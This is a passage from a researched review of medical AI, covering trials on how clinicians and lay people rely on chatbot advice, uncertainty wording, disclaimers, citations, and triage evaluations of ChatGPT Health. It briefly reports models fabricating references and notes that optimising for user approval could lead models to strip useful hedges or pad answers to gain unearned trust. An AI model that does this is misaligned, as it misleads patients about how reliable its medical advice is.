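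People without medical training sometimes got more from explanations. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of people reading radiology reports, some participants answered wrongly and then saw a wrong AI prediction, but the explanation of that prediction led them to the right answer. The researchers think explanations can prompt people to reconsider their own reasoning. An explanation in words may also be easier to question than a coloured patch on an X-ray, but no study here compared the two with the same readers.

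### When clinicians don't take good advice

A physician who rejected every AI recommendation would avoid automation bias but lose all the help too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) studied this second problem by having 50 physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine work through written cases, some using a language model and others using only conventional resources.

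Access to the model made no significant difference to the physicians' scores. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group with conventional resources, so the physicians with access to it left most of its apparent advantage unused.

One explanation is that the physicians refused good suggestions. Another is that they never saw them because they asked the model the wrong things or gave it too little of the case. Physicians would need to trust the model more in the first case and ask better questions in the second. The public has the same difficulty. In an Oxford trial that DeVerna and colleagues cite, people with a chatbot's help did no better than people without it, although the models did very well alone.

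The ConfiDx study of incomplete patient notes also hints at under-reliance. The two specialists were initially wrong in most cases where the model disagreed with them, yet seeing its output hardly improved their diagnoses. The model may also have been wrong in many of those cases, but the disagreement at least justified a second look.

Clinicians may also rate advice lower when they know it comes from AI, as the scores from Shekar and colleagues' unblinded physicians suggest. But a low opinion of the advice doesn't guarantee that they will reject it when it is wrong. The physicians in the Pakistani trial knew that their recommendations came from ChatGPT and had studied its weaknesses, yet they still followed some of the bad recommendations. Asking staff whether they trust a tool is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether they follow its wrong advice.

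*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explained advice made screening more accurate, but every piece of advice in the study was correct. When all the advice is correct, anything that increases reliance on it looks beneficial. A trial must include both right and wrong advice to show whether clinicians have learned to tell them apart.

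### How much protection expertise gives

No study described here gave the same wrong answers to patients and clinicians, so any comparison is indirect. The closest is the experiment by Shekar and colleagues, in which physicians had doubts about 44% of the AI's answers and lay readers accepted most of a sample of those doubted answers. This contrast is partly circular because the physicians' judgements defined which answers counted as inaccurate. Still, clinicians usually have something to compare an answer with, which the lay readers lacked.

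The physicians in that study were also checking answers, while those in the trials were diagnosing patients. A physician asked to check an answer starts by looking for faults, but one asked for a diagnosis may start from the AI's suggestion and look for evidence that fits it. This could be why physicians who can spot errors on request still miss them at work, although none of the trials tested this directly.

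Expertise protects clinicians less on questions outside their own specialty, which are often the ones they look up. Time pressure probably weakens that protection further, but these trials didn't measure it. The registration of Qazi and colleagues' trial, reproduced in Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists fatigue on long shifts, favoring speed over thoroughness, and unclear responsibility as likely causes of uncritical acceptance. These were reasons for running the trial, but its design could not test them. The physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and no patients waiting. If they were misled under those conditions, clinicians with less time are unlikely to do better.

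Clinicians have safeguards that patients lack. On a ward, a blood test, a colleague's objection or a patient's failure to improve under observation may expose a wrong diagnosis. The man who ate bromide went three months before his symptoms led him to go to hospital. Many patients who ask AI about their health see a doctor afterwards, but the rest have to rely on the answer and whatever information it includes about its limits.

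## Which ways of wording and displaying uncertainty help readers?

A short hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" can make readers more accurate when an AI system is often wrong. More elaborate displays have worked less well. In a 2026 trial, none of the three displays tested improved people's answers to medical questions, and one made people agree with the AI more often. The most useful wording for a worried patient probably says plainly what information is missing and what to do about it, but no trial described here has tested that.

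### Hedged wording

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges on 404 people recruited online in the United States. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers adapted these from answers Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong.

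One group saw the AI answers without hedges. For a second group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For a third, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

| Measure | AI, no hedges | AI, "I'm not sure, but" | AI, "It's not clear, but" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
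| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

Only the first-person hedge produced significant differences from the unhedged answers. People without AI still did best, so the hedge mostly undid the harm of a system that was wrong half the time. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw unhedged answers were right only 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without AI.

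Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. In the first-person group, people were right on 75.7% of questions with a hedged answer and 73.6% of those with an unhedged one. Both figures are about ten points higher than for the group that saw no hedges. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from people trusting all the answers less after seeing a few hedges.

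Hedging at random is less useful when the AI is usually right. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. At those rates, a randomly placed hedge helps only if the AI is wrong more than about 26% of the time. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, the hedge would lower accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points. These differences are small and come from an exploratory analysis, and the comparison between groups showed no loss of accuracy when the AI was right. Still, a developer would do better to hedge doubtful answers than to hedge at random.

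The hedge also made people less willing to use the system. A company that trains or selects models on user approval would therefore have a reason to remove the wording that made its users more accurate.

Readers also inferred different causes from the two hedges. About 21% of people who saw the first-person hedge attributed it to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw the impersonal one. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. In medicine, the right response depends on the cause. A parent who reads "I couldn't find the dose for children" should ask a pharmacist, but if the AI says "trials disagree about this treatment", the pharmacist may not know either.

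Small changes in wording can greatly affect whether readers rely on an answer when they have little else to go on. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which used trivia questions, people relied on answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The rate was 68% for "I would answer it's", which makes no claim about certainty. The hedges in the medical experiment had a much smaller effect, perhaps because a full explanation with links followed them.

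### Why longer answers seem more reliable

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability a model assigns to its answer with how confident readers are in that answer after reading the model's prose. People read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, then estimated the chance that each answer was right. The questions covered academic subjects and trivia, so this was not a medical study, and the models are now old.

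The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People reading the ordinary explanations were slightly better than guessing at telling them apart, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The explanations therefore left out useful information about uncertainty that the probabilities contained. On the multiple-choice questions, people's main error was overestimating the models' accuracy.

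In a second experiment with 179 people, the researchers varied both the stated confidence and the length of the explanation. Readers' trust rose appropriately as the wording went from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". But they also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer with its statement of confidence. The extra text did not help them detect errors, as the AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers. A model that learns to pad its answers to satisfy a checklist may therefore gain unearned trust.

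Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system that matches its wording to its probabilities. They kept only the ratings from cases where the wording happened to fit, with doubtful wording on low-probability answers and confident wording on high-probability ones. In this subset, readers were better at judging whether answers were correct, and the gap between readers and models narrowed for all three models. But no participants used such a system from start to finish. It would also need probabilities that track accuracy, and a model's stated confidence often doesn't.

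Judging the AI more accurately did not lead people to better answers. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people were right 33% of the time when they overruled the model, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Participants had only their own knowledge to rely on, whereas a patient who learns that a dose is doubtful can phone a pharmacist, so the warning may be more useful outside the experiment.

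### Percentages, diagrams and coloured words

A single hedge cannot show which part of a long answer is in doubt. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detail would help. Their 192 participants, most of them graduates and none in medical work, each answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was wrong on four. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one of these displays:

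- a percentage and a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer
- a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each
- the answer's words shaded red, with darker shades for words to which the model had given a lower probability

None of the displays made people more accurate. The group without a display was right 65.7% of the time and the groups with one between 61.7% and 64.8%, with no significant differences.

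Shading the less predictable words increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, and agreement rose for wrong answers as well as right ones. One likely reason is that most words in a medical answer are easy to predict, so most of the text stays unshaded and looks safe. A model can also give a high probability to the name of the wrong drug.

The diagram did not make people agree with the AI more often, but it made them check less. They opened a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without a display, and searched the web for 24.7% instead of 34.2%. They may have relied on the diagram rather than looking elsewhere. They targeted their searches better, searching for 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right, but their answers did not improve.

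The whole-answer percentage made people less confident in their own answers but did not significantly change how often they agreed with the AI. This doesn't prove that words work better than numbers, because the hedging experiment used different people and different AI answers. Villavicencio and colleagues also used percentages that the model itself stated, which may have been too high. More accurate percentages might have helped.

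The questions may also have been too hard for any display to help, since a warning to check an answer is of limited use to people who cannot judge what they find. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the results, but got only half the answers right.

### Words and numbers for risk

"Likely" and "rare" don't stand for fixed probabilities, so readers interpret them based on their own experience, how serious the outcome is and what they expect in that setting. A "rare" stroke may sound more probable than a "rare" rash. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) cites research showing that people interpret the same probability words very differently, and that expert panels and the public often disagree about what they mean. Numbers are more precise, but patients and doctors misread them too.

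In European medicine leaflets, a "common" side effect is one that occurs in between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people, and a "rare" one occurs in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. If a drug causes a rash in 2% of people who take it for a month, the rash counts as common, but a patient who doesn't know the scale could think that most people get it.

| Form | Wording | What the reader still has to work out |
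|---|---|---|
| Word | "A rash is a common side effect." | How often "common" is |
| Percentage | "The risk of a rash is 2%." | Which people, and over what period |
| Natural frequency | "Of every 100 people who take this drug for a month, about 2 get a rash and 98 do not." | Whether they resemble those people |

A natural frequency counts people in a stated group, so the reader can see what the number refers to. It takes more space and needs a real figure from a trial or register. If the figure is the model's guess, the precise wording makes it look like evidence.

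A reader may also need to know how certain the figure is. A 2% risk based on 50,000 patients is much better established than one based on 50. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested whether nine models could express both likelihood and certainty in words. They gave each model 100 simulated forecasts and had it choose one of seven terms for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for certainty.

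The main score, from 0 to 1, measured how consistently stronger words went with larger numbers. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for certainty. The models kept using moderate terms such as "somewhat certain", whatever the data showed. Giving the models the summary figures, so that they had nothing to calculate, did not help.

The low scores partly depend on the scoring method. A different measure of certainty raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57. The main method also gives lower scores to models that avoid extreme words, although avoiding them may be sensible in medicine. GPT-5.4's likelihood terms were close to published reference values, with an average error of 8 percentage points. Most of the other models were small, and no patients read the results.

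On this evidence, a developer could let a strong model describe how likely an outcome is, but should be wary of letting it describe how reliable the estimate is. Software could instead show the number of patients the estimate is based on next to the estimate.

### General disclaimers

A general disclaimer warns, whatever the question, that the system is not a medical professional. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 patient questions to each model three times and counted how many answers contained such a disclaimer. The rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022, to an average of 0.97% for four models from 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

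Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so an answer without a disclaimer could still contain a referral. They also reached the models through programming interfaces, which leave out any notice shown on a chatbot's own screen, and some warnings may have moved there from the answers.

They report a similar fall for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't fit their own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type. A simple average over the four models and three image types is about 10%, so the rate still fell, but by much less than they report.

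Across all models and years, disclaimers were most common in answers about symptoms (14.1%) and mental health (12.6%). They appeared in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about medication safety, where a mistake can do serious harm quickly.

The count doesn't show whether readers lost anything useful. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues (2024) in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust. But in an experiment by Shekar and colleagues, labels identifying the source of an answer did little to protect people from inaccurate advice.

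A disclaimer attached to every answer, like a constant "90% confident" label, cannot help readers tell good answers from bad ones because it is the same for both. At best it makes readers more cautious about every answer. Some participants in Kim and colleagues' study thought the AI hedged to avoid liability or because its makers had restricted medical advice, and a reader who thinks so has little reason to check the answer.

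Sharma and colleagues recommend including a disclaimer in every medical answer and adapting it to how serious the case is. The reasons for adapting disclaimers are stronger than the reasons for including them in every answer. The law may require some disclaimers, but developers shouldn't rely on them to prevent mistakes.

### Citations

A citation protects a reader only if the source exists and supports the statement, and the reader opens it. Newer models still fabricate references, as the rosacea study showed. It is harder to notice when a real source doesn't support the statement, because the link works and leads to a respectable site.

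*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) presents SourceCheckup, a framework for testing this second step. The framework prompts a model to answer a medical question in two or three sentences and give a web source for every medical fact. It then splits the answer into separate facts so that an evaluator can compare each with its source. Checking facts separately matters because an answer may cite a reliable page for a drug's purpose but leave its dose unsupported.

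A supplier's figure for citation accuracy can mean the share of individual statements that sources support or the share of answers that they fully support. If sources support 90% of statements, each answer contains five statements, and errors are independent, then sources fully support only about 59% of answers (0.9⁵). A hospital should ask for both figures, and for the share of statements about doses and warnings that sources support.

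Many readers don't open the links to sources in AI answers. In the raw data from Kim and colleagues' experiment, people clicked a link for 31% to 35% of answers, depending on the group, but reported relying on the linked sources for 64% to 72%. Some may have counted reading the list of links as relying on the sources. One participant assumed that an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it. People surveyed about whether they check sources will therefore probably overstate how often they do.

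People opened links more often in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. When they saw no uncertainty display, they opened links for about 56% of questions. The interface put the links and a search panel next to the answer, which may have encouraged checking. Some participants became suspicious when links were broken or irrelevant, but a false statement with a working link to a real hospital's website would not give them that clue.

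A link to the exact passage would save clinicians more time than a link to a forty-page guideline. Patients may get more from a quoted sentence in plain language, because they can compare the claim with the source without leaving the page. Both suggestions are design judgements that none of these experiments tested.

### Missing facts and urgent referrals

When one missing fact matters more than any medical uncertainty, a model can ask for it or explain how the advice changes with each possible answer. Asking keeps the reply short but only works if the person writes back.

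Jiang and colleagues propose a rubric with detailed rules for judging such questions. Before scoring, clinicians list the facts essential to the decision. A response that fails to ask for one of them can score at most 2 out of 5 for seeking information, however many other useful questions it asks, unless it deals with the gap in another acceptable way. To score 5, a response must also avoid unnecessary questions, which discourages a model from opening with a questionnaire when one answer would settle what to do.

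The rubric scores urgent referrals separately, and the highest score requires the referral to be timely, prominent and free of hedging that could affect care. So a model should hedge the diagnosis but not the instruction to seek care. For example, it could write, "This may only be a virus, but a baby this young needs to be examined tonight." Putting the instruction in the first sentence also protects people who stop reading early.

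### Grading the replies about the feverish infant

Jiang and colleagues' scale for expressed uncertainty shows how far a generic warning falls short. The table uses this scale to rate replies to the parent who left out the feverish baby's age.

| Score | What the scale describes | Reply to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | False certainty, with no limits acknowledged | It is a mild virus. Give fluids and check again in the morning. |
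| 2 | A generic hedge | Most fevers are viral, but they can be serious in very young infants, so consult a doctor. |
| 3 | Names the source of the uncertainty | It isn't possible to say how serious this is without knowing the baby's age. |
| 4 | Confidence fits the evidence, and known facts are separate from missing ones | Under three months, get medical help now. For an older baby, the next step depends on feeding, alertness and breathing. |
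| 5 | Also sorts conclusions by how firm they are, and gives a next step to reduce the uncertainty where relevant | The same advice, plus: a virus is more likely, but under three months only an examination and tests can rule out a serious infection. |

Some of these scores are debatable. One rater might give the generic reply a 3 because it mentions very young infants, while another might give it a 2 because it doesn't treat the baby's age as a missing fact. The conditional reply could earn a 5 because it gives a next step. The rubric is untested, so small differences in score mean little.

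The scale should also be used with the rubric's other scores. A reply that earns 3 for naming the missing age gives the parent no advice to act on unless they write back. The extra sentence in the top reply describes the uncertainty better, but the parent can act safely without it. Putting that sentence first would make the reply less useful, even though the information would be the same.

### Practices for patients and clinicians

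The trials cover only some of the practices that would suit each audience.

| Reader | Practice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Put any urgent action first, with a deadline | Clinical judgement |
| Patient | Ask for the missing fact, or explain how it would change the advice | Clinical judgement |
| Patient | Use a first-person hedge when the model itself is in doubt | Trial by Kim and colleagues, with randomly placed hedges |
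| Patient | Cut explanation that doesn't help the reader decide | Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, on non-medical questions |
| Patient | Avoid shading words by their probability | Trial by Villavicencio and colleagues |
| Patient | Give risks as counts of people, with the source | Judgement, supported by research on how people misread words |
| Clinician | Flag the particular recommendations that are in doubt | Trial of warnings with 72 physicians, using planted errors |
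| Clinician | Link each dose or warning to the passage that supports it | Judgement |
| Clinician | List the diagnoses still possible and the test that would separate them | Judgement |

There is less evidence about clinicians, because the experiments on hedges, length and displays did not focus on them, and Villavicencio and colleagues excluded people with medical jobs. A doctor might find a first-person hedge irritating, or might use the shaded words well because she knows which ones matter.

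Before buying a tool, a hospital could test whether the tool's uncertainty display helps staff by showing them a mix of right and wrong answers, with and without the display.

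## Do published claims about medical AI match how the systems perform in use?

Published claims about medical AI are often accurate about the test they are based on but a poor guide to performance in use. In a randomised trial led from Oxford, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of written cases when researchers gave them the full text. Members of the public using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Independent tests can also mislead. The most quoted finding about ChatGPT Health, that it understated the urgency of half of emergencies, is based on four written cases.

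### What an exam question leaves out

The writer of an exam question has already picked out the facts that matter. A question about the feverish infant would begin "A seven-week-old boy", and a model could answer it correctly every time. The developer could truthfully advertise that score, but it would be of little use to a parent whose message doesn't mention the baby's age.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this problem the "preformulation gap". Doctors close the gap by taking a history. In a 1975 study cited in the paper, the diagnosis a doctor made from the referral letter and the history agreed with the one finally accepted for 66 of 80 new outpatients. An exam question comes with the history already taken, so much of the diagnostic work is done before the model receives it.

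### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when ordinary people have to give an LLM the facts of a medical case. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed which of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, was right for each. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

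Participants imagined being the patient, chose a level of care, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Most did this for two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

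The models did well on conditions when they received the whole scenario, but less well on the level of care.

| Model | Right level of care, model alone | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition, mentioned in chats with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Users' final answers were even worse. Fewer than 34.5% named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% chose the right level of care. The control group chose the right level about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

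Information was lost both from users to the models and from the models to users. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. Users added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. In two conversations about the brain bleed, both users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that user to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

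Users also had trouble picking out the right suggestion. On average, the models' responses included 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The conditions that users wrote down were correct only slightly more often (38.7%). One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had done no better, so a company that relied on user satisfaction would have missed the problem.

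The scoring may explain part of the drop from 94.9% to 34.5%. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, so a model that listed several had more chances to be correct than a participant, who listed 1.33 on average. The comparison with the control group is fairer because people wrote the answers in both groups.

Rebecca Payne, one of the doctors on the study, warned in the University of Oxford (2026) announcement that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". The trial supports a milder claim about urgency, because chatbot users underestimated it about as much as the control group did. It gives her warning more support on diagnosis, because the control group was 1.57 times more likely to name a serious condition that needed ruling out. Nobody in the trial was ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully or less calmly.

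### Why the usual tests did not predict the result

Bean and colleagues checked whether simpler tests would have revealed the problem. They picked 236 exam questions about the same medical conditions and compared each model's score with its users' results. The two were largely unrelated, and users sometimes scored below 20% where the model had scored above 80% on the exam questions.

They also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, a common way to test medical chatbots. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and the simulated scores did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. The simulated results also varied much less, with most scenarios producing the same result in all ten runs. A supplier that has tested its chatbot only on simulated patients has therefore not shown how it performs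 with real ones.

### Would newer models do better?

All three models are now old, and their successors score higher on medical tests, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether users would benefit from them. When tested alone, the three models already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, so more medical knowledge could add little there. A newer model could help more by asking for missing facts and making its main recommendation harder to overlook.

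Other researchers ran a trial in China that enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, according to AI Analytics' copy of its registry record, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. It compared DeepSeek with a search engine, and Veeva lists its main question as whether people improve on their own first guess. The trial is larger than the Oxford trial and uses a different model, but that model is also more than a year old.

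A trial sponsored by the Lahore University of Management Sciences tests a different remedy, a structured chatbot meant to overcome incomplete symptom sharing and poor interpretation of advice. The trial compares it with an ordinary chatbot. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* lists the trial as still recruiting.

### What OpenAI claimed for ChatGPT Health

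OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a separate part of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records. In its announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and said it was meant to support medical care, not replace it. OpenAI also said more than 260 physicians had shaped how urgently the product encourages people to see a clinician, and promised "support that people can trust".

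These statements are compatible, but they leave users unsure about the most important case, which is deciding whether chest pain needs an emergency department. That decision is not strictly diagnosis or treatment, and the passage on urgency suggests that the product is good at it. OpenAI named HealthBench as its test but gave no score, error rate or list of known failures.

People bring their symptoms to general chatbots. Nearly one in five of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot involved assessing personal symptoms or discussing a condition, according to an analysis cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026).

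### The independent test

Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published the first independent safety evaluation in *Nature Medicine* on 23 February 2026. They wrote 60 cases across 21 specialties, and three physicians set the right level of urgency for each. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the team ran each case in 16 versions, producing 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, obstacles such as lack of insurance, and whether someone close to the patient played down the symptoms.

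ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that needed only home care. When family or friends played down the symptoms, its advice in borderline cases was much more likely to change, mostly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). It showed messages directing people to a suicide crisis line more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when someone described how they intended to harm themselves.

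In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. A patient who read only the recommendation would have missed the warning.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Medical Economics that the company welcomed the research but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, but in the test it had to give one recommendation from a single message. The spokesperson added that only a limited number of people had access and that OpenAI was still improving the model's safety and reliability before a wider release.

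Mount Sinai's announcement wrongly said that about 40 million people a day used the tool. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) gives that figure for people asking health questions anywhere in ChatGPT.

### Four cases behind the emergency figure

The strongest criticism came from outside the company. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined the released data and found that the emergency department was the sole acceptable answer in only four of the 60 cases. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Each case had 16 versions, and ChatGPT Health understated the urgency in 33 of the 64 responses.

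ChatGPT Health fell short of the standard in 28 of 32 asthma responses but only 5 of 32 ketoacidosis responses, so the combined figure of 33 of 64 describes neither condition well. The asthma standard is also open to dispute, because the patient could still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses, and the physician who audited the cases for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the emergency department was the only defensible answer.

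The original prompt also made the model choose one of four letters, rely only on the message and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four cases to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and varied the wording and the answer format.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Rated as too little urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with the original instructions | 16.7% |
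| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 20.8% |

The free-text answers looked worst partly because of how the graders scored them. Every free-text answer rated as not urgent enough advised the patient to get care the same day, which the graders recorded as "within 24–48 hours". For ketoacidosis without test results, the answers usually advised the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, get care that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to check or report.

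Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in their region. The models they tested may also have given different advice in different formats, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from scoring alone. They have withdrawn the broader claim, made in an earlier version of their paper, that natural conversation rescues triage performance.

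The 51.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in use, and nobody has published a better one. OpenAI's objection about follow-up questions is reasonable, but the Oxford participants could converse as long as they liked and still did no better than people using a search engine. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test with several turns of conversation and scripted patient answers. That would show whether a model uses the answers well, but a trial with real people is needed to find out whether patients would give those answers.

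### OpenAI's later claims

In June 2026, OpenAI reported that its newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), which covered 3,500 reviewed responses, physicians rated the model's answers above those other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The comparison may well be accurate, but it measures the quality of the text, which was not the main weakness in the Oxford trial.

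OpenAI also announced that the share of health responses flagged for a possible factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. It did not give the starting rate. A 71% fall could be from 10% to 2.9% or from 0.1% to 0.029%, and at billions of messages a week, these would leave very different numbers of people with a wrong answer. The figure depends, too, on what OpenAI's automated monitors can detect.

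### The Epic Sepsis Model

Disputes over whether medical AI performs as claimed predate chatbots. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a conventional prediction model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's documents reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for telling patients with sepsis from those without.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

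Timing explains much of the gap. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the three hours after sepsis began, the AUROC rose to about 0.80, close to Epic's figure. A high score at that point may reflect tests and treatment that doctors have already ordered, so it improves the evaluation result but gives them little warning.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as customers are meant to do before using it. Tuning the alert threshold could have changed how many cases the model caught and how many false alarms it raised, but AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic later released a revised model that hospitals could train on their own patients' data.

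### Pieces Technologies and its hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that used generative AI to summarise patients' conditions and treatment. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company, having alleged that this figure and similar ones were probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals.

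Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. The settlement imposed no fine and no court ruled on the claim, so the case does not establish that the rate was false. Pieces agreed that if it advertised such measures, it would explain what they meant and how it calculated them, or have an independent auditor check them.

A hospital would need those details to judge the number, because "severe" excludes some errors and a rate per sentence is much lower than a rate per summary. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000, reviewers would also have to check about 300,000 summaries, even if they found no severe hallucinations in them.

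### Documents that state a tool's limits

Developers can volunteer this information in a standard form. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2019) proposed a short document for any trained model, covering its intended use, the data behind it, its performance in different groups and its known limits. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* (Sendak and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea for clinicians, using a sepsis model at Duke University's hospital as its example. The one-page Model Facts label resembles a medicine label, with directions for use and warnings.

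The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, publishes a model card template for health products. Developers fill it in themselves, so a completed card is only their own account of the product unless someone else has checked it.

The disputes over ChatGPT Health, Epic and Pieces suggest what hospitals should look for in such a document.

| Entry | What a useful document states | A claim it would have clarified |
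|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Who should use the tool, for which decisions, and which uses are excluded | "Not intended for diagnosis or treatment" doesn't settle whether to ask ChatGPT Health about an emergency |
| Test population | How many people or cases, where, and whether real users took part | The Oxford models did well on written cases but not with the public |
| Error types | Missed cases and false alarms separately, with definitions and totals | "Severe hallucination rate" needs a definition and a unit |
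| Known failures | Particular situations in which the tool does badly | ChatGPT Health's advice shifted when relatives played down symptoms |
| Date and version | When the test took place and on which model | Results from February 2026 may not describe a product updated since |

Documentation for medical AI systems is often incomplete. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (Lu et al., 2022) compared Epic's documents for 12 models with published reporting guidelines. The documents typically covered fewer than half of the items that applied. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr et al., 2024) scored the public documentation of 14 radiology products approved for sale in Europe, and the median score was 29% of the possible points.

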